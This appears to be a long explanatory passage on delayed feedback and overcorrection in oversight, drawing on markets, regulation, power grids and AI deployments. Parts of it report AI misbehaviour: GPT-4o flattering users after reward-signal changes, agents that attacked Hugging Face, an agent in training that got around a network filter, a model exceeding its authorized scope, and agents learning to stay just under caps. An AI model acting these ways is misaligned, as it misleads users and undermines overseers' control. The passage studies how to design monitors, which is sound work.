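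The prospect of a halt lowers prices before trading stops. If most investors value a share at 95 and a few pessimists value it at 92, the price without a circuit breaker is close to 95. A breaker that halts trading at 93 pulls the price toward 92, below the trigger. Chen and colleagues find that the breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Volatility rises more when pessimists own less, because the price then has further to fall. Their model leaves out software errors and sudden shortages of buyers, two of the main reasons for having breakers, so it includes the harm from a halt but not the benefit.

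Evidence from real markets is divided on whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated toward their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction. An auction is less alarming than being unable to trade all day, which may explain the difference.

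The US market-wide breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. The S&P 500 did not reach the 13 percent level on any of the four days, though it ended March 16 down 12 percent. On April 4, 2025, after new US tariffs, the index fell 6 percent, which was not enough to trigger a halt.

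Even in China, the circuit breaker was only part of the problem. The Shanghai market fell by more than 5 percent on January 11 and by more than 6 percent on January 26, both after the breaker had been suspended. A breaker with a wider gap between its limits might have stayed in use through the month, but it would not have prevented the decline.

### The liquidations of October 2025

Automatic rules can also drive a crash. On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency traders who had borrowed money to bet on rising prices began to run out of collateral, and exchanges' software automatically sold their positions, a step called *liquidation*. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions within 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded. Bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 to below $105,000.

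Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger the next. If each fall of 1 percent leads to sales that push the price down another g percent, an initial fall of 5 percent grows to 5/(1 − g) percent, or 10 percent when g is 0.5. If g is 1 or more, the fall continues until buyers return or no indebted traders are left. This loop has hardly any delay, so faster software would not have stabilized it. Liquidation protects the exchange and its lenders from unpaid debts, and it works best when it sells at once.

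On Binance, the largest exchange, a faulty measurement added to the damage. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, dropped to about 65 cents there while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so it liquidated some customers who would have been solvent at outside prices. As with the US index in 2015, the automatic rule worked as designed but used a wrong number. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for this error and similar ones with two other tokens.

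Crypto exchanges have no shared circuit breaker, and it would be hard to run one. If a single exchange halts, sellers can go to another, while traders who hold opposite positions on two exchanges can no longer manage one of them. Concentrating trade on one venue has drawbacks even in conventional markets. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center stopped trading on the CME for more than ten hours, and investors around the world could not adjust their futures positions.

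### Regulators on AI trading

Regulators have so far published more warnings about AI trading than reports of crashes it caused. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that ETFs managed with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for other actively managed funds. The IMF warned that such funds might all sell at once during market stress, and advised exchanges to review their circuit breakers and collateral rules.

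The Bank of England also warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, without anyone having intended this. A circuit breaker could limit the resulting fall but would not reveal who caused it. In a survey the Bank published with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, firms described only 2 percent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. That figure covers finance generally, not just trading, and predates most of today's AI agents.

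### What AI deployments would need

Three features of markets make automatic halts practical. First, a price summarizes what thousands of traders are doing, and everybody accepts it as the number to watch, even though it can be wrong or stale. No comparable number shows whether a fleet of AI agents is behaving properly. The agents at OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face produced many separate signals, none of which crossed an agreed limit.

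Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. An AI developer can similarly stop the copies of a model that run on its own servers, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It can't stop copies that others have downloaded, or competitors' agents. Shares stay with their owners when trading pauses, but stopping an agent halfway through changing a company's database may leave the database unusable.

Exchanges can cancel some completed trades. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30 percent or more. Canceling a trade returns both sides to where they were, but a company cannot make data secret again once an AI agent has copied it and sent it elsewhere. An automatic halt for AI agents therefore has to act earlier than one for stocks, before an action takes effect.

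Knight's unconnected $2 million limit is a closer model for this than a market-wide breaker. A developer can cap how much each agent spends, how many files it copies or how many outside computers it contacts, and have software block anything beyond the cap. These limits don't require measuring the whole fleet's behavior, but they wouldn't stop a harmful action small enough to stay below them.

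## Overcorrection when the supervised party adapts

Unlike the water in a shower, people, companies and AI agents can change their behavior in response to how a supervisor acts. An AI agent with a spending cap may learn to stay just below it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms under AI regulation similarly design products around the legal categories, which moves some of the harm elsewhere instead of removing it.

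When agents adapt to enforcement, this can create a cycle that neither side intends. Rule-breaking rises while enforcement looks weak, but enforcement tightens only after reports arrive. It then stays tight until later reports show an improvement, long after many agents have stopped breaking the rules.

### Itkin's model

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, describes this cycle with one equation:

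x'(t) = x(t)·(1 − x(t))·[a − C·p(x(t−Δ))]

Here x is the share of agents that break the rules, and Δ is the overseer's delay. An agent gains a by breaking the rules instead of following them, and punishment reduces its payoff by C. The probability of punishment, p, depends on how many agents were breaking the rules a time Δ ago. The bracket is therefore the average advantage of breaking the rules now. The factor x(1 − x) comes from evolutionary game theory, where agents copy whichever behavior has the higher payoff. It makes change slow when almost everyone behaves the same way.

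The overseer responds to the reported share along an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

The threshold x_c is the share at which the chance of punishment reaches 50 percent. The sharpness k determines how abruptly the overseer goes from tolerance to punishment as the share passes that threshold.

The share stops changing when punishment exactly cancels the gain, at p = a/C. Call this balance point x*, and let u be a small deviation from it. Near x*, the bracket equals −C·p'(x*)·u(t−Δ), where p'(x*) is the slope of the curve. The equation then becomes

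u'(t) = −b·u(t−Δ), with b = C·x*·(1 − x*)·p'(x*)

This is the shower equation again, with b as the correction rate, so its stability limit of π/2 gives a critical delay of π/(2b).

Itkin's worked case uses a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72. At balance, the punishment probability is 2/7, or 29 percent, which the overseer reaches when 63 percent of agents break the rules. The slope there is about 2.04, so b is about 3.34 and the critical delay is 0.47 in the model's units of time. At that delay, a full cycle lasts four times as long as the delay, or about 1.9 units.

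An overseer who finds 63 percent too high can change the balance in several ways. The next table, calculated from Itkin's formula, shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | Rule-breakers at balance | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Itkin's case | 63% | 0.47 |
| Response twice as sharp (k = 20) | 67% | 0.25 |
| Penalty twice as large (C = 14) | 54% | 0.37 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.20 | 11% | 1.14 |

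Larger penalties and sharper responses both raise the gain, so the loop tolerates less delay. Responding at a lower level of rule-breaking reduces the gain and allows more delay, because rule-breaking spreads slowly when there are few rule-breakers to copy. But an overseer with a low threshold has to punish more often when violations are rare, which makes false accusations a bigger concern.

Past the critical delay, the swings grow only up to a limit. With y = ln(x/(1 − x)), the equation becomes y'(t) = a − C·p(x(t−Δ)). In Itkin's case, y can rise at a rate of at most 2 and fall at a rate of at most 4.6, so it can overshoot the balance by at most 2Δ upward and 4.6Δ downward before the correction changes direction. Itkin also proves that just past the critical delay, the swings start small and settle into a steady cycle, whatever the sharpness.

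With very long delays, the overseer acts like a switch, and a cycle in this case takes about 4.7 delays. (If y rises at a rate r and falls at a rate f, the cycle takes (r + f)²/(r·f) delays. That is 4 when the two rates are equal and about 12 when one is ten times the other.)

### Agents that react, learn or ignore

The equation treats agents as a well-mixed population, so Itkin also simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behavior. The overseer averages this behavior into an alarm level and punishes agents according to the alarm level from Δ steps earlier.

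Itkin compared three kinds of agents. Fixed agents choose actions at random with constant probabilities and ignore the overseer. Reactive agents respond at once to the latest alarm they see, which is already old, and keep no memory of earlier steps. Learning agents use a simple form of reinforcement learning that records how well each action has worked in each situation. Itkin ran each combination of delay and agent type 50 times with different random numbers. The table gives the share of runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

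| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run is called "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeded 40 percent at any point in its second half. In these runs, the average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent, so the share swung widely but radical agents did not take over.

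The result for fixed agents follows from the design, since agents that ignore the overseer can't form a feedback loop with her. The runs with reactive agents are the clearest evidence for the theory. All of them were stable without delay and 90 percent were stable with a delay of two steps, but at three steps 62 percent were runaway. Reactive agents break the rules more whenever the alarm is low, and the punishment arrives after many others have done the same.

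Learning agents remember past punishment, so they exploit fewer of these quiet periods. Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay. But learning also introduces instability, since only about 42 percent of learning runs were stable even without delay, compared with all of the reactive runs. A faster overseer would therefore fully stabilize the reactive agents but only partly stabilize the learning agents.

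Sharper enforcement increased the runaway share with learning agents, as the formula predicts. At a delay of 15 steps, the share rose from 16 percent at a sharpness of 3 to 52 percent at 10 and 64 percent at 40.

An overseer that learned how forcefully to punish reduced runaway from 32 to 20 percent of runs at a delay of six steps, but smaller oscillations became more common. With 50 runs per condition, the drop in runaway could be due to chance. Itkin acknowledges that the overseer's training used some information that should have reached it only after the delay.

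### How far the result extends

One independent researcher wrote the preprint, and no one else seems to have replicated it or published a critique yet. Itkin checked some of the choices that might have driven the results. The ranking of the three kinds of agents stayed the same on a denser network and with runaway limits from 30 to 50 percent, but the percentages changed a lot. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, the runaway share was 100 percent with the lowest limit and 64 percent with the highest.

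The learning agents are also far simpler than current AI systems. They distinguish only 36 situations and can't plan or communicate, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages. Agents that coordinate might exploit quiet periods together and make the swings larger, while those that anticipate the overseer's next move might stop before they are punished and make the swings smaller.

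Related models support the mechanism but show that it isn't universal. *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also finds a critical delay in a game with inspection and punishment, but the delay affects how cooperation replenishes a shared resource rather than what the overseer sees. Itkin cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of models in which delay never destabilizes a mixed population. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) produces cycles by letting the intensity of enforcement evolve with the level of cooperation. When enforcement changes gradually, it lags behind behavior even if the overseer has no fixed processing delay, so a cycle doesn't prove that such a delay exists.

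Whether an agent can gain by timing its violations depends on which conduct the overseer punishes. In Itkin's model, an agent faces punishment for what it does now, with a probability based on what the crowd did earlier, so breaking the rules is safest just before enforcement responds to a rise in violations. Many real penalties instead apply to past conduct, as when a regulator fines a firm in 2027 for something it did in 2025. If good records make that fine equally likely whenever the violation took place, the firm gains nothing by choosing when to break the rules.

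*Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) simulates penalties of this kind. The overseer calculates each fine when she detects the violation but collects it later. Longer delays made punishment less effective, which is a problem of late correction rather than overcorrection. The paper reports no sign of a cycle with a period equal to the delay. That doesn't rule out the cycle in Itkin's model, which would have a period of about four times the delay.

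Delay can also make enforcement ineffective. Itkin's companion paper cites a simulation of content moderation by Truong and colleagues (2025), in which removing illegal posts has a negligible effect if it takes longer than about two weeks.

The companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), adds an overseer who sometimes mistakes useful posts for dangerous ones and dangerous posts for useful ones. Delay and misclassification did not compound each other. Delay caused instability through the alarm, while misclassification caused harm among the few users who connect separate communities. The total value that users produced hardly changed, even when a measure combining wrongful suppression and missed threats among these users with the cost of enforcement more than doubled. A faster overseer would still misclassify posts, and one who looks only at total value might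 not notice these mistakes.

### Telling a delayed cycle from other causes

Oversight that alternates between strict and lax doesn't have to be reacting to old information. New incidents may keep arriving, a change of government may reverse the rules, or officials may have found out that a measure was badly designed. These explanations predict different patterns:

| Cause of the swings | What starts the next swing | Corrections after the problem has shrunk | Effect of shortening the delay |
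|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed overcorrection | The effects of the last correction | Keep growing for a time | Swings come faster and get smaller |
| Fresh shocks | A new outside event | Stop growing | Swings get smaller but still follow the events |
| Politics | An election, lobbying or fading attention | Follow whoever has influence | Little change |
| Learning | New evidence about the measure itself | Become smaller and more specific | Officials fix mistakes sooner |

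The most distinctive sign that delay is causing a cycle is that the cycle's period depends on the delay. In loops like Itkin's, a cycle at the stability limit lasts about four times the delay. It lasts longer if the swings are dying out, or if rule-breaking rises and falls at very different speeds. A single match between period and delay could be a coincidence. It would be better evidence if an overseer halved her delay and the cycle then became shorter.

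Another sign of overcorrection is that corrections keep growing after the problem has shrunk. In a steady cycle four times as long as the feedback delay, enforcement peaks a quarter of a cycle after rule-breaking does, when rule-breaking is already back at its average. Testing for this requires a measure of the problem that doesn't depend on the overseer's effort, since more inspections usually find more violations. Politics can produce the same sign, because a legislature may still be writing a strict law after the scandal that prompted it is over.

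Delay and shocks can also work together, because even a stable loop can amplify random shocks into irregular waves. Both then contribute to the waves, since the shocks set them off and the delay affects how the loop responds.

Long records are also rare. A company that takes 64 days to correct a problem, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case, would have a cycle of at least 256 days, so five cycles would take at least three and a half years. The EU's AI Act has six and a half years between proposal and obligation, and at that pace five cycles would take at least 130 years.

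### Financial regulation after a crash

Finance has the longest record of rules alternating between strict and weak. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis leads to strict laws, public attention fades, and the financial industry lobbies to weaken the laws. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of his earlier article, describes the weakening phase as hesitant implementation, weak enforcement and finally erosion of the law itself. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern to 1720, when the South Sea Bubble burst and an angry British Parliament banned companies from forming without a royal charter.

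Some of these laws did overshoot. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that auditors check companies' internal controls, which proved too expensive for smaller companies. Regulators relaxed it in 2006, and Congress exempted many newly listed companies in 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under close supervision. Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the original threshold was probably too low, but that Congress may have overcorrected by setting the new one too high.

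The timing doesn't fit a cycle whose length is set by delay. US lawmakers took about four years after the 1929 crash to separate commercial banks from securities underwriting, and about two years after the 2008 crisis to pass Dodd-Frank. If delay set the cycle's length, the later cycle should have been roughly half as long. Coffee reports that the laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact for about half a century, whereas Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most.

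Dodd-Frank was meant to make the next financial crisis less likely. The problem it addressed was how easily a large bank's failure could spread, which had not necessarily shrunk by 2010. Its arrival after the worst of the crisis is therefore not clear evidence of a correction that kept growing while the problem shrank.

Coffee's own explanation is mainly political. Banks are few and well organized, so they keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. He notes that Europe moved more slowly than the United States and hasn't reversed its rules in the same way, and he suggests that no single party or election can redirect the European Union. This comparison is only weak evidence against delay as a cause, because Europe may also have done less, and a feedback loop with a long delay can be stable if its gain is low.

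Outdated information may still contribute to the cycle. After years without a crisis, strict rules can look unnecessary even though they prevented one. Lawmakers who then relax them are reacting to the effects of their predecessors' corrections, like a bather who turns the tap back too far once her first adjustment takes effect. Coffee's examples don't show how often this happens.

### A flattering chatbot and its cold successor

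In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

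OpenAI's model had adapted to what its overseer measured. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their approval can produce flattery even when feedback is immediate. The tests before release had a similar weakness. Formal evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

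OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, within five days of starting the release. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, drew the opposite complaint, with many users finding it cold. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and saw no increase in flattery in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported criticism of this change too. In November, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer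 by default" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities*, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could be preachy, overly cautious and "cringe".

A five-day feedback delay seems too short to explain ChatGPT's swing from flattering to cold, back to warm, and then too far again. A loop with that delay would swing about every three weeks, but GPT-5 appeared 100 days after the rollback was complete. In the meantime, people used the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered more balanced.

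If OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering because of what happened in April, the relevant delay could be longer. It would run from the April complaints to GPT-5's release, a little over three months, and a full cycle would take more than a year. OpenAI reversed course within eight days of the release, far too soon to fit such a cycle.

The complaints also don't fit on a single scale from cold to flattering. According to TechRadar, users at first found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI itself criticized GPT-5.2 Instant for needless refusals and for unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some of the anger in August came from people whose work depended on older models that OpenAI had suddenly taken away.

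Differences between users explain more of the overcorrection than delay does. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. If some want warmth and others dislike it, each change draws complaints from a different group, however quickly the company reacts or rolls it back. Letting users choose a tone addresses this.

OpenAI's later corrections were smaller and more specific, which suggests the company was learning. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 2026), OpenAI promised a more natural tone. It adjusted that model again a few weeks later and once more after that, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*. One of these updates reduced long answers full of bullet points, a much narrower fault than flattery.

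### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its most advanced work several times after the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and from reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India. GPT-6 Astra is the company's flagship model.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls |
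| August 18 | It announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models; its largest planned training run stays on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts the largest run |
| September 3 | It begins to release Astra |
| September 20 | An agent in training gets around a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot; OpenAI stops that run |
| By September 25 | It pauses all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
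| September 28 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

New problems explain much of this sequence. If the September 20 incident triggered the wider pause, as the Press Trust of India reports, OpenAI reacted to something new within five days. The Associated Press instead ties the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. In that case, OpenAI reacted weeks late, and delay is a more plausible cause. Reuters reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, so shelving it was a response to a current problem rather than one that had already shrunk.

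The time between OpenAI's two stops is not enough to tell whether feedback delay caused them. On July 25, two months before the wide pause in September, OpenAI stopped using the main model from the Hugging Face incident. A feedback loop with that incident's 64-day delay would oscillate too slowly to have produced both stops. A five-day delay could produce stops that close together, but two stops are too few to establish a period. Commercial pressure to release new models could also explain why OpenAI restarted work when it did.

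The restart in August deserves as much attention as the pauses. Agents that aren't running cause no incidents, so a pause without incidents is little evidence that it is safe to resume. A company that restarts because incidents have stopped is reacting to its own correction, and it will probably have to stop again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which is a better condition than a few weeks without incidents. Outsiders could check for a cycle caused by delayed feedback if the company published the number of incidents per hour of agent activity and the dates when it tightened or loosened its controls.

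## Fast automatic loops under slow human supervision

A driver with cruise control chooses a speed and leaves the throttle to the car. The car corrects for hills and wind within moments, and the driver acts only when she wants a different speed. People can steer machines that react much faster than they do by choosing a target and letting an automatic loop correct the errors.

Engineers call this arrangement *cascade control*. An inner loop holds a quickly changing quantity at a target, and an outer loop measures the result people care about and adjusts that target. In a shower, the inner loop can be a thermostatic valve that senses the water before it enters the long pipe, so it corrects the temperature almost at once when someone runs the kitchen tap. The bather, as the outer loop, still feels every change several seconds late but has little left to correct.

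### How an inner loop helps a slow overseer

The benefit is largest for processes that grow by themselves. The self-copying program in the earlier example grew at a rate of 1.4 per day, too fast for a security team with a three-day delay to control through proportional correction.

Suppose an automatic filter reacts within minutes and cleans infected machines at a rate of 5 per day. The infection then fades at a rate of 3.6 per day. If the team adjusts the filter's target in proportion to what it saw three days ago, the deviation x from the target follows

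x'(t) = −3.6·x(t) − K·x(t−3)

where K is the strength of the team's correction. This is the equation for a process with natural damping, which no delay can destabilize as long as K is at most 3.6. The team is as slow as before, but it now supervises a process that settles by itself. This holds only while the outbreak is small enough for the filter to handle.

### How much faster the inner loop has to be

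Engineers commonly make the inner loop at least three to five times as fast as the outer one. An inner loop that takes time to reach its target adds phase lag to the outer loop. If the inner loop settles at a rate n times the outer loop's crossover frequency, the added lag is arctan(1/n). That is 45 degrees for equally fast loops, 18 degrees when n is 3 and 11 degrees when n is 5. A designer who aims for a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees can accept a lag of 11 or 18 degrees, but perhaps not 45.

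The mathematical basis is *singular perturbation theory*, which grew out of work by the Soviet mathematician Andrei Tikhonov around 1950. It describes a slow quantity x and a fast one z by

x' = f(x, z) and ε·z' = g(x, z)

where a small ε makes z fast. The idea is to hold x still, find the value at which z settles, and put that value into the first equation. This leaves a simpler equation for x alone. If z settles quickly enough for every fixed x, and the simpler equation is stable too, then the whole system is stable near its balance point for every sufficiently small ε.

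Suppose the number of abusive accounts on a platform deviates by x from the level its staff tolerate, and the deviation grows by 5 percent a day. Staff set an automatic filter to remove 15 percent of the deviation per day. The filter's actual rate of removal, z, approaches this target with a time constant of ε days:

x' = 0.05x − z and ε·z' = 0.15x − z

If the filter reached its target instantly, the deviation would fade at 10 percent a day. When ε is one day, the fast and slow timescales stay separate, and the deviation fades at about 12 percent a day without oscillating.

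With ε at 30 days, separation fails. The deviation oscillates with a period of 110 days, and each cycle is 2.5 times as large as the last. This happens even though the filter always reaches a fixed target and the staff's rule would work if the filter responded promptly. The limit on ε here is 20 days, the time in which the deviation would grow 2.7-fold if nobody acted. The theorem guarantees that such a limit exists, but engineers have to work out its value for each system.

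### Layers of control in a power grid

North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a guide from the body that oversees the reliability of these grids, sets out how successive layers respond:

| Layer | Time after a disturbance | What responds |
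|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators release stored energy, which slows the fall |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on generators raise output |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Control-center software and dispatchers adjust power plants |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Operators bring reserves into place and replace those already used |

Governors correct frequency errors proportionally. At a typical setting, a 3 Hz error would change a generator's output by its full capacity, so a fall of 0.1 Hz raises output by about 3 percent of capacity. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency below 60 Hz. Secondary control then restores it, using measurements that most control centers collect every two to six seconds. Dispatchers can therefore spend minutes on a problem that would have become dangerous within seconds without the governors.

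The layers also need a rule to keep them from counteracting each other. Suppose a neighboring area loses a power plant and the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. Governors in the home area add 50 megawatts (MW), which flow to the neighbor. Software that measured only the flow across the border would register 50 MW of unplanned exports and signal the home area's plants to cut output, canceling the governors' response. The control centers therefore subtract the governor response expected at that frequency, here 50 MW, from the unplanned exports, which leaves an error of zero.

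NERC notes that grids lose a generator somewhere every day, so operators get constant practice with these failures. Everyone agrees that frequency is the measure to watch. Voltage is harder to monitor because it varies from place to place.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributed the collapse to a combination of factors, most of which concerned voltage.

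Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Coils called shunt reactors absorb it and lower the voltage. Generators can produce or absorb it.

Half an hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* dates the first oscillation to 12:03–12:08 and the second to 12:19–12:22. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation by the panel, gives their frequencies as 0.63 and 0.21 Hz. Each swing took only a few seconds. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol that made the grid better at damping the swings, rather than trying to counter each one. They connected more lines, reduced the flow to France and held the direct-current link between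 the countries at constant power.

These measures worked, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations because the voltage was at times low. They had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

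| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
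| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and pushed more plants past their limits. Operators had no time to decide which reactors to connect and then connect them.

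The automatic systems were also poorly suited to the problem. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as the rules required, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, worked as designed, but it was intended mainly for shortages of generation and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved such a cascade.

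UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel as saying that more inertia, which gives more time to respond when frequency falls, would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with Europe. The panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically and having generators respond directly to voltage. Both measures would extend the fast inner loop to voltage, which operators had been controlling partly by hand.

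The blackout shows how a successful human correction can use up the safety margin of a quantity it was not aimed at. It is not evidence against cascade control itself, because the inner loop for voltage was incomplete.

### Automated monitors under human review

An AI developer can build oversight in similar layers. Preset permissions determine what an agent may do without asking. Automated monitors check its actions and block or pause those that seem to break a rule. People investigate the serious alarms, review samples of what the monitors let through, and revise the rules.

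*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of human oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. The compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. A radiologist can keep up because each report is held until she reviews it. Nobody can keep up with a fleet of agents that takes thousands of actions a minute, so software has to make most of the real-time corrections there.

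The monitor has to act by itself in most cases, because otherwise its alarms wait in a queue for people to review. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are serious violations. A monitor that catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions raises about 1,019 alarms, of which 1,000 are false. If people have to review each alarm before anything happens, the inner loop is as slow as they are. If the monitor immediately pauses each flagged action, a thousand harmless actions are delayed, which may be tolerable if people can release them quickly.

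One way to divide the work is to let software tighten controls automatically but let only people loosen them. A mistaken pause is then easy to undo, while a mistaken permission might not be. But automatic restrictions can also cause harm, as they did in the blackout. Disconnecting from a grid with high voltage protects a power plant's equipment, but when many plants did it at once, they brought the grid down. Pausing some AI agents could likewise cause failures elsewhere if other agents depend on their work.

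The first of three main objections to relying on a fast automatic layer is that somebody has to oversee that layer too. In Spain, some plants had protection settings below the voltage they were supposed to withstand, and some disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. The settings were wrong before April 28, but a fault in a protective device can go unnoticed until the device has to act. People can find such faults in advance by testing the monitors with known violations. These tests can be infrequent if the settings rarely change, but software that is updated every week needs new tests every week.

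A monitor may also share the faults of the system it watches, especially if both are AI models with similar training. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of violations get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 5 percent get past both. Adding copies of the same monitor doesn't solve this, just as majority votes did not remove the AI agents' systematic errors in the beer game. A different kind of check helps more, such as a fixed spending cap that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

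The third objection is that people still correct the inner loop's target slowly. If a rule forbids the wrong thing, a fast monitor enforces the mistake thousands of times before anyone changes the rule. This is the most basic limit of cascade control. People still have to choose the targets, and they can keep up only if the right targets change slowly. New kinds of misbehavior may appear faster than a committee can write rules for them, in which case the fast layer protects only against the kinds that existing rules cover.

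Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. A person is in that position if she nominally supervises a monitor but can neither test nor change it.

### A model of when to take back control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat oversight as a repeated choice between two modes. In one, a person directs a project with AI help and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, an AI agent works alone with minimal safeguards. Having the person in charge costs more, and each handover adds a further cost.

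Incidents come in clusters because an early mistake can mislead the agent later. In the model, the rate of incidents is a constant baseline plus a contribution from each past incident that fades with time. Checking weakens these contributions. If each incident directly triggers 0.8 others on average, it leads to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, incidents in total, including itself. If checking halves that average to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7.

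Two sets of records support the assumption that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Taking earlier incidents into account improved the predictions. The same was true for 9,017 decisions by agents in a benchmark with conflicting goals. The researchers call both tests exploratory, and the labels for the coding incidents are provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one incident causes the next, since a hard task could cause several.

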